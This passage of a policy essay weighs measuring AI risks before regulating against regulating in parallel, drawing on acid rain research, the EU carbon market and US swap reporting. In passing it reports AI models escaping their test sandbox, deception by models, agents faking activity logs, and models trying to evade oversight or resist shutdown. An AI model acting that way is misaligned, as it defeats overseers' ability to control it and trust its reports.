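A good track record does not solve the problem either, because someone who greatly exaggerates tiny risks can score almost as well as someone who gets them right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1%. This affects only forecasts of very rare events, and standard scoring methods barely penalise it. It would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common method, and about a trillion with another, to be 95% confident that the more accurate forecaster would score higher.

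Some AI risks are easier to estimate. Governments can learn about fraud or cyberattacks from past cases, and Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of test results or economic effects can be useful. For extinction risk, they advise governments to choose policies that help across a wide range of estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. Such policies meet the formula's condition at almost any value of *q*, because they do little or no net harm if the risk is not real.

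A reader commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. The reader added that governments should also check that their policies would help if the risk were high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom, because they think a democratic state should not do so based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This principle is defensible, but it does not follow from the unreliability of the forecasts. Somebody else could agree that the forecasts are unreliable and still put the burden on the companies that create the risk.

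### What the formula leaves out

Most importantly, the formula treats *T* as the same whether or not the government acts. A rule that requires developers to report incidents or share test results could produce the data sooner. Suppose the data would take five years to arrive if the government waited but only three if it acted. With the original numbers and *K* at 3, acting early would prevent expected harm of 10 over the five years. If the rule proved unneeded, it would last only three years, so its expected cost would be 0.8 × (2 × 3 + 3), or 7.2, and acting would be better. The original formula slightly favours waiting because it assumes an unneeded rule would last all five years, at an expected cost of 10.4.

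Legislatures also need time to respond to the data. The Transformer essay considers a case in which legislation takes another two years after a dangerous ability appears. Added to a five-year wait, that makes seven years, which is past the six-year break-even point.

The formula includes irreversible damage from a rule but not from the risk itself. If the risk is real and five years of waiting would add a permanent loss of 3, the same size as *K*, the expected harm from waiting rises to 10.6 and acting becomes slightly better than waiting. For a risk of mass death, the permanent loss would be far larger.

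The formula also leaves out two considerations that favour waiting. The first is that the rule may work poorly even if the risk is real. A badly aimed rule might prevent harm worth 7 a year instead of 10, and then waiting would be better no matter how long the data took. The second is that a government that measures first may write a better rule at the end.

### Ten years of research on acid rain

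The United States has already tried researching a disputed risk for years before regulating it. Acid rain forms when sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides from power plants and vehicles return to the ground as acids. In 1980 Congress created the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP), a ten-year programme to study the causes and effects of acid rain and recommend what to do. Members of Congress kept introducing bills to control the pollution, but none became law until 1990.

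GAO's *Acid Rain* (1987), a review by Congress's auditors, found that the acid rain research programme was behind schedule. Annual spending had risen from $17 million in fiscal year 1982 to $86 million in 1987, for a total of about $304 million. The programme had promised its first overall assessment for 1985 but had not published it by early 1987. A new research director was rewriting it with too few staff, and several agencies had to review and agree on every important document.

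The annual reports came out between 6 and 13 months late. They made no policy recommendations, because officials thought the science was still too uncertain. The programme had also cut back the work on economic effects that the law required. Officials expected to have enough information for recommendations by 1990, but they expected some questions to remain open, including the effects on forests and buildings. GAO concluded that politicians would still have to weigh the risk of avoidable environmental damage against the risk of paying for controls that did not work.

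With the formula's numbers and *K* at 3, waiting would have been slightly better for a legislator who expected useful answers in 1985. With a ten-year wait, acting would have been better, by 20 to 18.4. These numbers do not describe acid rain, but they show how a late research programme can reverse the case for waiting.

The programme ultimately cost about $500 million. According to Reason's *No Pap* (1990), it found that industrial pollution caused most of the acidification in eastern lakes and streams, which the industry had disputed. It also found that only 4% of the sampled lakes were acidic and that there was no evidence of harm to crops, which contradicted some environmentalists. So the research corrected errors on both sides, as supporters of measuring first would hope.

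It is less clear how much the law relied on these findings. In the winter of 1990 J. Laurence Kulp, a former research director of the programme, wrote in *Acid Rain* about the main bills already before Congress, which would cut sulphur dioxide by about 10 million tons a year, roughly half of what coal-burning plants emitted. He called this a "crash effort" that would cost tens of billions of dollars. Congress passed the Clean Air Act Amendments later that year with a 10-million-ton goal.

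The National Academies trace the law's best-known feature, a market in emissions, to the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group that suggested it to the new administration of George H. W. Bush. Bush had promised to be "the environmental president", and his counsel liked a market-based solution. Utility executives objected, as did environmentalists who thought polluters were buying their way out of the problem.

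The Scientist's *Confronting Acid Rain* gives a more favourable account of the research programme and treats the 1990 law as its legacy. The research must have given legislators some confidence that sulphur emissions were a cause of the damage. But *Benefit-cost implications of acid rain controls*, an evaluation of the programme's final assessment, found important gaps in the costs and benefits that mattered most for policy, so after ten years Congress knew much more about lakes than about whether a given cut in emissions was worth the cost.

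The delay may have had one benefit. A law passed in the early 1980s might have required every plant to install particular equipment, and the market that came later cost less than people had predicted. But the market came from a new policy idea that did not depend on a decade of sampling lakes.

### Monitors before limits

The sulphur dioxide market needed accurate measurement from its first day. The government gave power plants a limited number of allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions. A plant could sell any allowances it didn't need, and had to buy more if its emissions exceeded them. At the end of the year every plant needed enough allowances to cover its emissions, so a measurement error changed the number of allowances it owed.

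The 1990 law therefore required plants to install monitors that continuously measured the gas leaving their smokestacks. The first group, mostly large coal-burning plants, had to have them running by November 1993, more than a year before their limits took effect in January 1995. Most of the other plants had to install monitors by January 1995, five years before their own limits took effect. If a plant had no acceptable data for some period, the law required regulators to treat it as if it had been running without pollution controls, which gave plants a strong reason to keep the monitors working.

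Congress set the limits and the monitoring duty in the same law, before it had the data. It gave the monitoring duty an earlier date, so supporters of measuring first can point out that the limits began only after the monitors were in place. The European carbon market later started without verified emissions data of this kind.

The US acid rain programme had good results, and people who warned about the cost of acting had overestimated it. The Environmental Defense Fund's *US Program to Cut Acid Rain has Helped the Planet* reports that emissions fell 30% below what the law allowed, at a fraction of the projected price. The group had proposed the market, so it had a reason to praise it, but the White House's *Acid Rain Program Benefiting Environment, Human Health* also says that the programme far exceeded its reduction goals at a fraction of the predicted cost.

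Congress had an advantage that AI legislators lack. Instruments for measuring sulphur dioxide in a smokestack already existed in 1990, and a ton of the gas is the same substance whichever plant releases it. A chip that reliably counts its own training operations still needs years of development, and two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ greatly in capability.

Even excellent monitors could not show whether the limits were strict enough. For that, researchers had to keep studying lakes and forests. According to NAPAP's *National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program Report to Congress*, Congress asked the programme to continue and report on the results. NAPAP (2011) found that the cuts in power plant emissions were not enough for the most sensitive regions to recover fully.

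## The argument for regulating in parallel

Measuring first works only if the missing data arrive while governments wait. Casper and colleagues argue that much of the data about AI will not arrive unless the law requires it. Their argument has four premises:

1. Developers hold much of the evidence about AI risks, and they have reasons not to record or publish it.
2. The existing evidence mostly covers harms that are easy to measure or have already happened.
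3. Process rules, which govern how developers work and what they document, produce the missing evidence cheaply.
4. Process rules need little measurement beforehand.

They conclude that ignorance can be a good reason to delay substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules now. If premise 3 is true, the cost-of-waiting formula supports the same conclusion, because a cheap rule that does little lasting damage is worth having even when the risk is fairly unlikely.

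### Why the data may not arrive

Lawyers often advise companies not to put dangers in writing. Casper and colleagues quote a legal guide's example of a well-meaning engineer who emails a supervisor about a possible design fault. That email may later implicate the company in a lawsuit. They also cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, an American case, to show how a company's internal communications about risk can count against it in court. A developer that never assesses a danger has no such document for an opposing lawyer to find.

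A legal duty to document would change this incentive. If every developer had to write a risk assessment, a missing one would itself be a violation. Casper and colleagues also want courts to be able to compare a defendant's documents with those of other developers, so that a company with unusually thin safety work would stand out.

Their example of skewed evidence is bias in language models. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to make hostile statements about a group of people, and anyone can check whether the training worked. But models that pass this check still describe different groups in subtly different ways, which is much harder to detect. A government that relied only on the available evidence could conclude that developers had solved the problem.

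Researchers' interests also affect what gets studied. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites an analysis of 100 prominent AI papers from 2008 to 2019, only 2% of which mentioned any possible negative effect of the technology. It also cites a study of a few prestigious universities, where 88% of AI faculty had received funding from large technology companies or worked for them. These figures are a reason to doubt that researchers left to themselves will cover the risks evenly, though they don't prove that particular findings are wrong, and the papers predate today's frontier models.

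### Fifteen proposals

Casper and colleagues propose fifteen goals for regulation. The table groups them by the record that each would mainly feed.

| Record | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Compute accounting | Register frontier models; document basic facts such as a model's scale; document computing resources, their providers and their location |
| Incident records | Report substantial incidents; monitor models after release and report on their use; protect and reward whistleblowers; label AI-generated content |
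| Evaluations | Set up government AI institutes; assess risks internally; commission outside risk assessments; report on risks and plans to reduce them |
| All three, or safeguards in general | Document security measures; document shutdown procedures; give documents to regulators and, in redacted form, to the public; let courts compare developers' documents |

The proposals on compute would let a government find out which large models exist and roughly where developers trained them, but would not specify how developers should count compute. A company could document its compute honestly and still leave out what it used to generate synthetic data, unless an accounting rule required the company to include it.

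In February 2025 Casper and colleagues checked how many of the fifteen goals seven jurisdictions had met. The EU had met nine fully and five partly. The UK and the US had each fully met only one, by having a government institute. No jurisdiction let courts compare developers' documents. The column for Brazil should be read with caution because it counts a bill as law when only the country's Senate had passed it.

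The American column has changed most since then, mainly because of state laws. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists its main duties, which include publishing plans for managing catastrophic risks, issuing reports on new models with the results of safety assessments, reporting incidents and providing internal channels for whistleblowers. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. In Europe, duties for general-purpose models have come into force.

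Congress has moved more slowly. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require incident reports, plans for managing severe risks and review by independent organisations. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that one sponsor hoped for a hearing in November. According to the other sponsor's office, the bill would put the matters covered by the three state laws under federal control.

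### What companies already publish

Developers disclose some information. Bengio and colleagues find that developers now commonly publish the results of pre-release tests in a "model card" or "system card", along with basic details of how they trained the model and what its limitations may be. Some companies also publish reports on how they manage risk. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI published its own account and gave outside investigators access.

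But a company that discloses voluntarily chooses what to leave out. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed a model escaping its test environment, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Outsiders could not tell whether the other developers had had no escapes or had not disclosed them. Even OpenAI had not disclosed everything, since Reuters later tied the company to the hijacked German website.

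Companies can also weaken their voluntary commitments. KQED cites an assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain dangers. A company could just as easily stop publishing its test results.

Voluntary disclosure therefore weakens premise 1 but supports premise 3. If developers already publish something, a law requiring it burdens them little but also adds little evidence. A legal duty adds the most evidence where companies would rather not disclose. In those cases they are also likely to resist it, and a regulator needs to check their answers.

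### What documentation costs

Casper and colleagues argue that fifteen duties would not be too much work, because documentation is generally far less burdensome than limits on what developers may build or release. They add that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most demanding practices, such as risk assessments and staged model releases.

California's experience gives this reply some support. Most of SB 53's requirements apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million and a model over the law's compute threshold. Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited outside analysts' estimates that only a few models exceeded it. Even the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, praises the law in *California's AI law works by staying narrow* for choosing disclosure and incident reporting over approval before release, and expects the reports to help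 legislators write better rules later.

However, SB 53 is cheap partly because it involves little checking. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which influenced the law, recommended "trust but verify". *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (ARI, 2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group of people the law protects. A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company classed as a large developer.

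Outside audits would cost more. Casper and colleagues describe their proposal for outside risk assessments as simply a documentation requirement, but someone has to pay the assessors, give them secure access to the model and answer their questions. If an assessment cost $5 million, it would equal 1% of a $500 million development budget but half of a $10 million one. Audits are therefore much easier to justify for only the largest developers than for all developers.

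Liability is the less obvious cost. Casper and colleagues argue that documents improve a developer's behaviour because courts and the public can use them. If courts do use them, companies will pay lawyers to review every sentence and will sometimes lose cases. Documents with no legal consequences are cheap, but they give developers less reason to be careful. The threat of lawsuits may also lead companies to write vaguely in the documents the law requires. A regulator could reduce this problem by asking for specific facts, such as how many tests a developer ran and how many the model failed.

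Premise 3 is therefore convincing for registration and basic facts about a model. It is less certain for audited risk assessments, which would probably produce better evidence but cost more.

### How much groundwork a reporting duty needs

A government can start a register of frontier models with little more than a threshold and a form. Incident reporting needs more preparation, because developers have to know what to report. The state office decided that the Hugging Face attack did not qualify under SB 53, so the law's reporting duty produced no report.

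The definition of a reportable incident is complicated enough that published summaries of it differ. KQED wrote that developers had to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. National Law Review also lists deception by a model, the category closest to the attack. Common formats matter too, as US regulators learned when they required reports on swaps, a type of financial contract, and received data they could not easily combine.

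A legislature can require this groundwork in the same law that imposes the duty. Under a bill described in the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, the US Department of Commerce would set the reporting thresholds after consulting developers, researchers and security officials. Developers would have seven days to report dangerous activity and could add details later. Reportable activity would include a model trying to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, even if nobody had been hurt.

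But the same bill would have Commerce decide which models are capable enough for the duty to apply. The department would need evaluation baselines to do that, many of which are still unreliable. The FRONTIER Act likewise bases its obligations on what a system can do. A compute threshold is cruder, but it would let either duty start sooner.

So premise 4 is true of registration, and nearly true of incident reporting if the law uses a simple test for who is covered. Drafting a definition and a form takes far less time than the ten-year study of acid rain did. Officials will probably need to read some real reports before they can get the definition or the form right. Outside risk assessments are different because assessors cannot say much about a model's danger without a sound method and a baseline.

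### Collecting the wrong evidence

Casper and colleagues call their proposals "risk-agnostic", meaning they do not depend on which AI risks turn out to matter. A reporting duty is hard to keep neutral in this way, because whoever writes the form must choose what it covers. If it covers deaths and injuries, companies will build systems to detect those and may pay less attention to agents that fake their activity logs.

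Researchers they themselves cite found that many benchmarks for harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general abilities. If a law had required developers to report those scores, each new generation of models might have looked safer simply because it was more capable. Evidence required by law can be as skewed as evidence developers volunteer, and it also has official backing.

The FRONTIER Act would have the government license competing organisations to verify developers' work, rather than write one testing method into law. The government would let these organisations improve their methods and revoke the licence of any whose work proved unreliable. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that has long promoted this model, welcomed the bill for taking this approach. But if developers can choose among the competing verifiers, they may prefer a lenient one, and the government might find out only after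 a model that passed had caused harm.

The fifteen proposals would also produce much more evidence of harm than of benefit. The main exception is the duty to report how people use a model and what effects it has. A legislature that received incident reports for several years without this information could easily overestimate the danger.

### Could reporting lead to stricter rules?

Developers may fear that their documents will lead to tougher regulation or more lawsuits. Casper and colleagues accept that this happens and can harm companies, but reply that policymakers would still have to decide on stricter rules, and would do so because the evidence had persuaded them. They call it "very precarious" to argue that a democratic society needs protection from information about what it consumes. Hiscott adds that process rules alone cannot amount to major overreach, because that would require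 lawmakers to pass new substantive rules.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a register of models makes a ban inevitable. It works less well for liability, which courts can expand without a legislative vote. A developer that supports disclosure but worries about lawsuits could reasonably ask for limits on how courts use its reports. Such limits would weaken the incentive that Casper and colleagues want documentation to create.

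### Tobacco and fossil fuels

Casper and colleagues also argue that industries facing regulation over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change promoted biased science and insisted that there was not enough evidence to act. They print three quotations without names and invite readers to guess which one is about AI. In one, a cancer doctor tells the US Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In another, from 1990, the physicist Fred Singer calls climate science too uncertain to justify drastic action. The third, which is about AI, comes from a 2024 letter by members of Congress who opposed SB 1047.

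They end by quoting S. J. Green, who headed research at British American Tobacco in the 1960s and 1970s and helped run its campaign of delay. He later split with the company and wrote that a demand for scientific proof was "usually the first reaction of the guilty".

This history is good evidence about companies' incentives. A company that expects a rule to cost it money gains from every year of delay, and calling for more research is a respectable way to seek that delay. According to Hiscott, British American Tobacco was also concealing evidence of smoking's dangers while Green worked there. Governments should be wary when a company claims that the evidence is too weak, especially if the company holds much of that evidence.

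Past calls for more evidence are a poor guide to whether any particular request is sincere, because honest sceptics and people who want to stall use the same words. The examples also all concern risks that turned out to be real. A fair count would include cases where asking for more evidence prevented a bad rule. Acid rain is a mixed example, since the research corrected some environmentalists as well as the industry.

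The timing differs too. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so the doctor who testified the following year was asking for more evidence when strong evidence already existed. There is no comparably strong evidence for an AI catastrophe.

Hiscott acknowledges another difference, that some leaders of AI companies publicise the risks of their own products. Her cynical explanation is that they may exaggerate the danger so that regulators will depend on them for advice. That is possible, but if both denying and admitting a risk count as signs of self-interest, a government can learn little about the risk from either.

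A more useful test is whether people who ask for evidence help collect it. Bommasani and colleagues do well on this test because they also called for a registry and incident reporting. A company that demanded proof of harm while opposing any duty to share its incident logs would do badly.

### Acting under uncertainty

Casper and colleagues mostly leave substantive rules for later. Tokson (2024) goes further in arguing for regulation in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*. Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, published the piece in Lawfare two weeks before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill Tokson called a small step in the right direction.

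He points out that governments already regulate risks they cannot calculate precisely, including those from climate change, pandemics and genetic modification, although he accepts that AI is more uncertain than these. He also rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's principle that controversial beliefs cannot justify limits on freedom, arguing that it would invalidate a large share of existing law if taken seriously.

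Tokson thinks the risk of extinction can be roughly estimated by splitting it into three parts: the chance that developers build AI far more capable than people, the chance that such AI would have goals that conflict with human interests, and the chance that it would then cause extinction. Each part has imperfect precedents, such as the AI systems that already beat people at chess or the species that humans have driven extinct. Multiplying the three chances gives the total, so small disagreements about each can produce a large disagreement about the total. Chances of 50%, 30% and 20% give a total of 3%, while 70%, 50% and 30% give about 10%.

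When a technology carries a non-trivial risk of catastrophe, Tokson recommends a "maximin" strategy, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose a government has three options, with invented losses in billions of dollars:

| Policy | Loss if AI is safe | Loss if AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 1,000 |
| Require reports | 1 | 800 |
| Restrict dangerous models | 50 | 200 |

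Maximin selects the restriction because its worst loss, 200, is the smallest. It would do so even if the chance that AI is dangerous were one in a million, which is why Tokson limits the strategy to non-trivial risks. With these numbers, a government that minimised its expected loss would wait if the chance of danger were below about 0.5%, require reports if it were between 0.5% and about 7.6%, and restrict models if it were higher.

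The case for substantive rules therefore depends partly on which experts a government believes. Tokson cites a survey in which most AI experts gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equivalent. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave 3%. Using the numbers in the table, restrictions are the better choice at 10% and reports at 3%.

A restriction also has to work. If developers could avoid it by distilling a large model into a smaller one, the loss from dangerous AI might stay close to 1,000, and even maximin would then favour requiring reports. Tokson also allows that the benefits of AI a rule would block may outweigh the harm it prevents.

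His argument defeats the claim that uncertainty alone rules out regulation, for both substantive and process rules. It gives the most support to substantive rules that do not depend on a precise measure of danger. One example is SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut down models under their direct control, because a regulator could check for a working shutdown procedure without knowing how dangerous the model was. A ban on releasing models that give novices "substantial help" with a biological weapon would still need a baseline.

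## Carbon trading and swap reporting: rules before data

Supporters of regulating in parallel expect an early rule to help produce the data it lacks. Two cases from outside AI show that this can happen quickly or very slowly. In January 2005 the European Union opened a market in carbon dioxide emissions without knowing how much most of the plants it covered emitted, and by May 2006 it had verified figures for most of them. At the start of 2013 the United States began to require reports on swaps, a type of financial contract, without telling companies what format to use. Standard data fields did not become compulsory until almost ten years later.

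### What Europe did not know

The EU Emissions Trading System covered about 12,000 installations, such as power stations, steelworks and cement plants. Like the American sulphur dioxide market, it used tradable allowances, each covering one tonne of carbon dioxide. The total number of allowances set the cap on emissions, and governments gave most of them to operators for free.

To set the cap and divide it up, governments needed to know how much each installation had emitted. Buchner, Carraro and Ellerman (2006), in *The Allocation of European Union Allowances*, call the lack of these figures "perhaps the biggest problem" in the process. The lack surprised most people, because every country had a reasonably good inventory of its national emissions. But officials had calculated those inventories from national energy-use statistics, which did not show what each installation emitted.

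Governments also lacked the legal power to demand the figures, so they asked companies to volunteer them. Where officials already had some plant data, the companies' figures could differ from it by up to 20%. Germany wanted to base its allocation on 1990 emissions, but nobody could reconstruct reliable figures for individual plants that far back. Only Denmark had no serious data problem, because it already ran an emissions trading scheme.

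Companies had a reason to exaggerate their past emissions, since higher figures could bring them more free allowances. Ellerman and Buchner (2006), in *Over-Allocation or Abatement?*, add that officials cross-checked the figures and that companies would have objected to inflated claims by competitors. But there was little time for checking. According to Ellerman and Joskow (2008), in *The European Union's Emissions Trading System in perspective*, the EU issued the law in October 2003 and wanted each government's allocation plan by the end of March 2004. Only five plans arrived on time, and the last plan was not approved until June 2005, months after the market opened.

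The caps were also very close to forecast emissions, which made small forecasting errors matter more. Governments were aiming for a cut of only 1% or 2%, while weather, economic growth and other factors can move emissions by 5% to 10%. For example, a government might forecast 100 million tonnes and issue 98 million allowances. If a mild winter and slow growth reduce emissions to 95 million tonnes, 3 million allowances are left unused even though nobody has tried to cut emissions. If the government had issued only 50 million allowances, the same error would have reduced the shortage from 50 million to 45 million.

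### The price collapse of April 2006

Traders knew how many allowances existed but had to guess how much companies were emitting. Before the market opened, analysts expected a price of 8 to 12 euros per allowance. The price reached 20 euros within months and was close to 30 by April 2006. On 21 April, a trade newsletter ran the headline "CO2 price still too low". People at the time attributed the rise to cold weather and expensive gas. Ellerman and Joskow add that power companies short of allowances were buying, while many companies with a surplus had not yet started to sell.

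Operators had to submit independently verified emissions reports by 31 March, as Chevallier-Cordonnier (2006) explains. A few weeks later, governments began to announce their totals for 2005. On Monday 24 April an allowance cost 29.20 euros. The next day the Netherlands and the Czech Republic announced that their emissions were 7% and 15% below what they had allocated, and the price fell by about 10%. France and the Walloon region of Belgium then reported surpluses, and Spain reported a smaller shortage than traders had expected. By Friday's close the price was 13.35 euros, 54% lower than on Monday.

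On 15 May the European Commission (2006) published data for more than 9,400 installations. Four countries were missing because their registries, the electronic accounts that hold allowances, were not yet working. Using figures updated to October, Ellerman and Buchner found that governments had allocated allowances for 2,087.9 million tonnes in 2005, against emissions of 2,006.6 million, a surplus of 81.3 million tonnes, or 3.9%. The balance varied widely between countries. Lithuanian installations had about twice as many allowances as they needed, while British ones emitted 17.7% more than their allowances covered.

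A surplus of allowances can arise because governments handed out too many or because companies cut their emissions in order to sell allowances. Telling the two apart requires an estimate of what companies would have emitted without the market. Ellerman and Buchner started from the emissions figures that companies had volunteered, which roughly describe 2002, and added the emissions growth they would have expected by 2005. They then lowered the starting figures to see how much companies would have had to exaggerate for the market to have had almost no effect.

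| Million tonnes of carbon dioxide | Companies' own figures | Figures lowered by 6.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions around 2002 | 2,078 | 1,946 |
| Expected in 2005 without the market | 2,150 | 2,014 |
| Verified emissions in 2005 | 2,007 | 2,007 |
| Implied cut | Nearly 145 | About 8 |

Ellerman and Buchner thought exaggeration on that scale was unlikely. They concluded that the market had probably cut emissions by 50 to 200 million tonnes in 2005, and that governments might also have issued up to 100 million too many allowances.

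These ranges are wide because the only baseline for judging the results was the same unreliable figures that governments had used to set the caps. Verified reports from 2005 onwards could not fix this, since nobody could go back and measure emissions in 2002. People who want to measure first can fairly point out that a year or two of compulsory reporting before the market opened would have provided a baseline.

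### How an allowance became worthless

The price recovered slightly after April, stayed near 15 euros until September 2006, then fell steadily and reached zero in March 2007. First-period allowances could cover emissions only in 2005, 2006 or 2007, so spare ones had no use once it was clear that companies would have more than they needed. Allowances for the second period, from 2008 to 2012, still traded at around 20 euros. If companies could have kept their old allowances for 2008, traders would have bought the cheap ones and held them, and the two prices would have stayed close together.

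EU law let each government decide whether allowances could be carried forward, and all except France and Poland chose not to allow it. The Commission then required governments that allowed carryover to deduct the carried allowances from their next caps, which removed the benefit. The second period coincided with the EU's binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and the EU did not want failures in the trial to make those targets harder to meet.

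Ellerman and Joskow call this restriction one of the major design flaws of the trial period. It left companies with almost no financial reason to cut emissions for most of 2007, but it also stopped the surplus from loosening the caps that counted towards Kyoto. A government that sets a limit using bad data therefore has some reason to prevent its mistakes from carrying over into the next limit.

### Was the trial worth it?

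Ellerman and Joskow defend the first period by arguing that the EU never meant it to reduce emissions much. It was mainly meant to build the registries, reporting rules and verification that the second period would need. The law had set out a separate three-year period from the start, so this defence was not invented after the price collapsed. But their report had a sympathetic publisher, the Pew Center on Global Climate Change, whose president used the foreword to urge the United States to start its own scheme.

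By their standard, the trial did well. The European Commission (2007) reported that 99% of installations handed over enough allowances for their 2006 emissions by the deadline. Governments also gained legal powers they had lacked. In 2006 Germany made data collection compulsory for installations in the scheme because officials had verified only a small share of the figures they needed for the next allocation, according to DEHSt's *Preparations for second trading period* (2006). The Commission relied on the 2005 data when it reviewed the second round of national caps, which together were about 13% lower than the first caps and 6% lower than actual emissions in 2005.

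Europe could have obtained the same data by requiring verified reports in 2005 and 2006 without a cap. The United States had done much the same with sulphur dioxide, making power plants install monitors before their limits began. The first European caps would have been more accurate. But companies would have had less reason to cooperate, because in 2004 they supplied data to establish a claim to free allowances. Europe would also have given up whatever cuts the early prices produced, which a later estimate put at 50 to 100 million tonnes in each of the first two years. And accurate monitoring does not prevent surprises, since the price of sulphur dioxide allowances roughly halved after the first emissions reports even with monitors in place.

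Better data did not solve the problem of forecasting either. The caps for the second period were based on actual emissions, but the 2008 financial crisis cut industrial activity, and the European Commission says that a large new surplus of allowances held the price down throughout the period.

Some effects of the trial outlasted it. Power companies received most of their allowances free but could still charge customers for the allowances' market value. IEMA's *Crashing carbon prices puts EU climate policy to the test* (2006) reports an estimate by the campaign group WWF that German utilities would make windfall profits of 31 to 64 billion euros by the end of 2012. Ellerman and Joskow reply that much of the rise in electricity prices came from fuel costs. The windfall profits resulted from free allocation, not missing data, but they show that a trial can transfer a lot of money that nobody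 gives back.

### Swap reports in seventy formats

A swap is a contract between two parties to exchange payments. Suppose a company has borrowed $100 million at a variable interest rate and worries that rates will rise. It agrees to pay a bank a fixed 4% a year on $100 million, and the bank agrees to pay it the variable rate on the same amount. If the variable rate rises to 6%, the bank owes the company a net $2 million for that year.

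Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies arranged most swaps privately. When banks started to fail, regulators could not tell who owed what to whom. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 therefore required companies to report every swap to a data repository, a company that keeps a database of trades. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the main US regulator of these markets, was supposed to search the databases for positions large enough to endanger the financial system.

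At the start of 2013, companies began reporting interest rate swaps and some credit swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults. In March, O'Malia (2013), one of the agency's commissioners, told an industry audience that the data were unusable. His speech, *CFTC's Implementation of Dodd-Frank*, explained that the agency had told companies what information to send but not how to format it, so more than 70 swap dealers each used the format of their own internal systems. The rules also required over a thousand data fields for each swap, and many arrived empty. The agency was receiving only thousands of swaps a day, but none of its programs could load them without crashing.

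If dealers use 70 formats with a thousand fields each, the regulator has to match up to 70,000 fields to a common standard. If the CFTC had published the standard first, the matching would still have been needed, but each dealer would have matched its own thousand fields and known what they meant. In March 2012, before reporting began, an advisory subcommittee had given the agency recommendations for standardising financial data.

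The best-known detail in O'Malia's speech is that staff could not find the "London Whale" in the files. This was the nickname of a JPMorgan Chase trader whose enormous credit swap positions cost the bank about $6 billion. O'Malia blames the formats, but JPMorgan disclosed the losses in May 2012, more than seven months before reporting began, so the files would have contained those trades only if dealers had also reported older contracts. The crashes and the incompatible formats are better evidence, because they do not depend on which trades were in the files.

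Little had improved a year later. In *Disruptive Data* (O'Malia, 2014), the commissioner described staff searching each repository's website and then scrolling by hand through more than 200 columns for each swap. One repository estimated that it handled 60 million messages a week. Two economists worked full-time to produce the CFTC's weekly summary of the market.

O'Malia had criticized how the agency wrote its rules, but others found similar problems. An opinion piece in Risk.net, *CFTC does the right thing on trade reporting*, says that the repositories adopted incompatible templates and that some barely checked what they received, so a company could report a swap on $1 quadrillion, or one based on a commodity called "ASDFGH". The article also cites a study of a year's trades in which CFTC staff found more than 250,000 interest rate and credit swaps, worth some $30 trillion on paper, without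 a valid code identifying the companies involved.

The CFTC fixed swap reporting in small steps. In August 2013 its staff issued guidance on 30 data elements for one type of credit swap, and in January 2014 the agency set up a team to review the reporting rules. In December 2015 it published draft specifications for 120 elements. It adopted a compulsory standard only in September 2020, and companies had to follow it from December 2022.

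### Why the carbon data were ready sooner

Swap data would probably have taken longer than carbon data to become useful under any rule, because the CFTC had set itself a harder problem. Carbon officials needed one number from each plant, and they could add a tonne from a steelworks to a tonne from a power station. If a plant was missing, the total was slightly too low. The CFTC needed to know who owed what to whom under contracts with very different terms, so the same company had to appear under the same identity in every report. A quarter of a million trades lacked a valid identity code, so even a correct total could not show which bank was in danger.

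But the European system also had better checks. Companies gained from reporting high emissions in 2004, when higher figures brought more allowances, and low emissions from 2005, when every tonne used one up. Officials had checked the voluntary figures only hurriedly, but an outside verifier had to approve the later ones, and companies paid 40 euros for each tonne their allowances didn't cover. In swap reporting, some repositories accepted almost anything, so a dealer could apparently meet its duty with unusable data.

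Europe also standardized the form of the records. Each country ran its own registry, but a single EU regulation kept the registries highly uniform, and they all reported to a central log in Brussels. The CFTC left decisions about format to the dealers and repositories. By the time it wanted to change the formats, companies had built their systems around them and would have to pay to rebuild those systems.

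The first European allocation also had an end date, so governments had to write new plans for 2008. The CFTC had no such deadline and could keep postponing a full repair. But an end date alone would not have been enough. If the swap rules had expired after three years, the agency would have had to write new ones with very little readable data. The common format and the outside checks therefore seem to have mattered more than the end date.

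### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Compute accounting is much like carbon accounting. Most plants calculate their emissions by multiplying the fuel they burn by a standard factor, rather than measuring them at the chimney. Developers similarly estimate training compute by multiplying parameters by training tokens. A regulator could copy the European system by requiring one verified compute figure for each model, reported in a fixed format.

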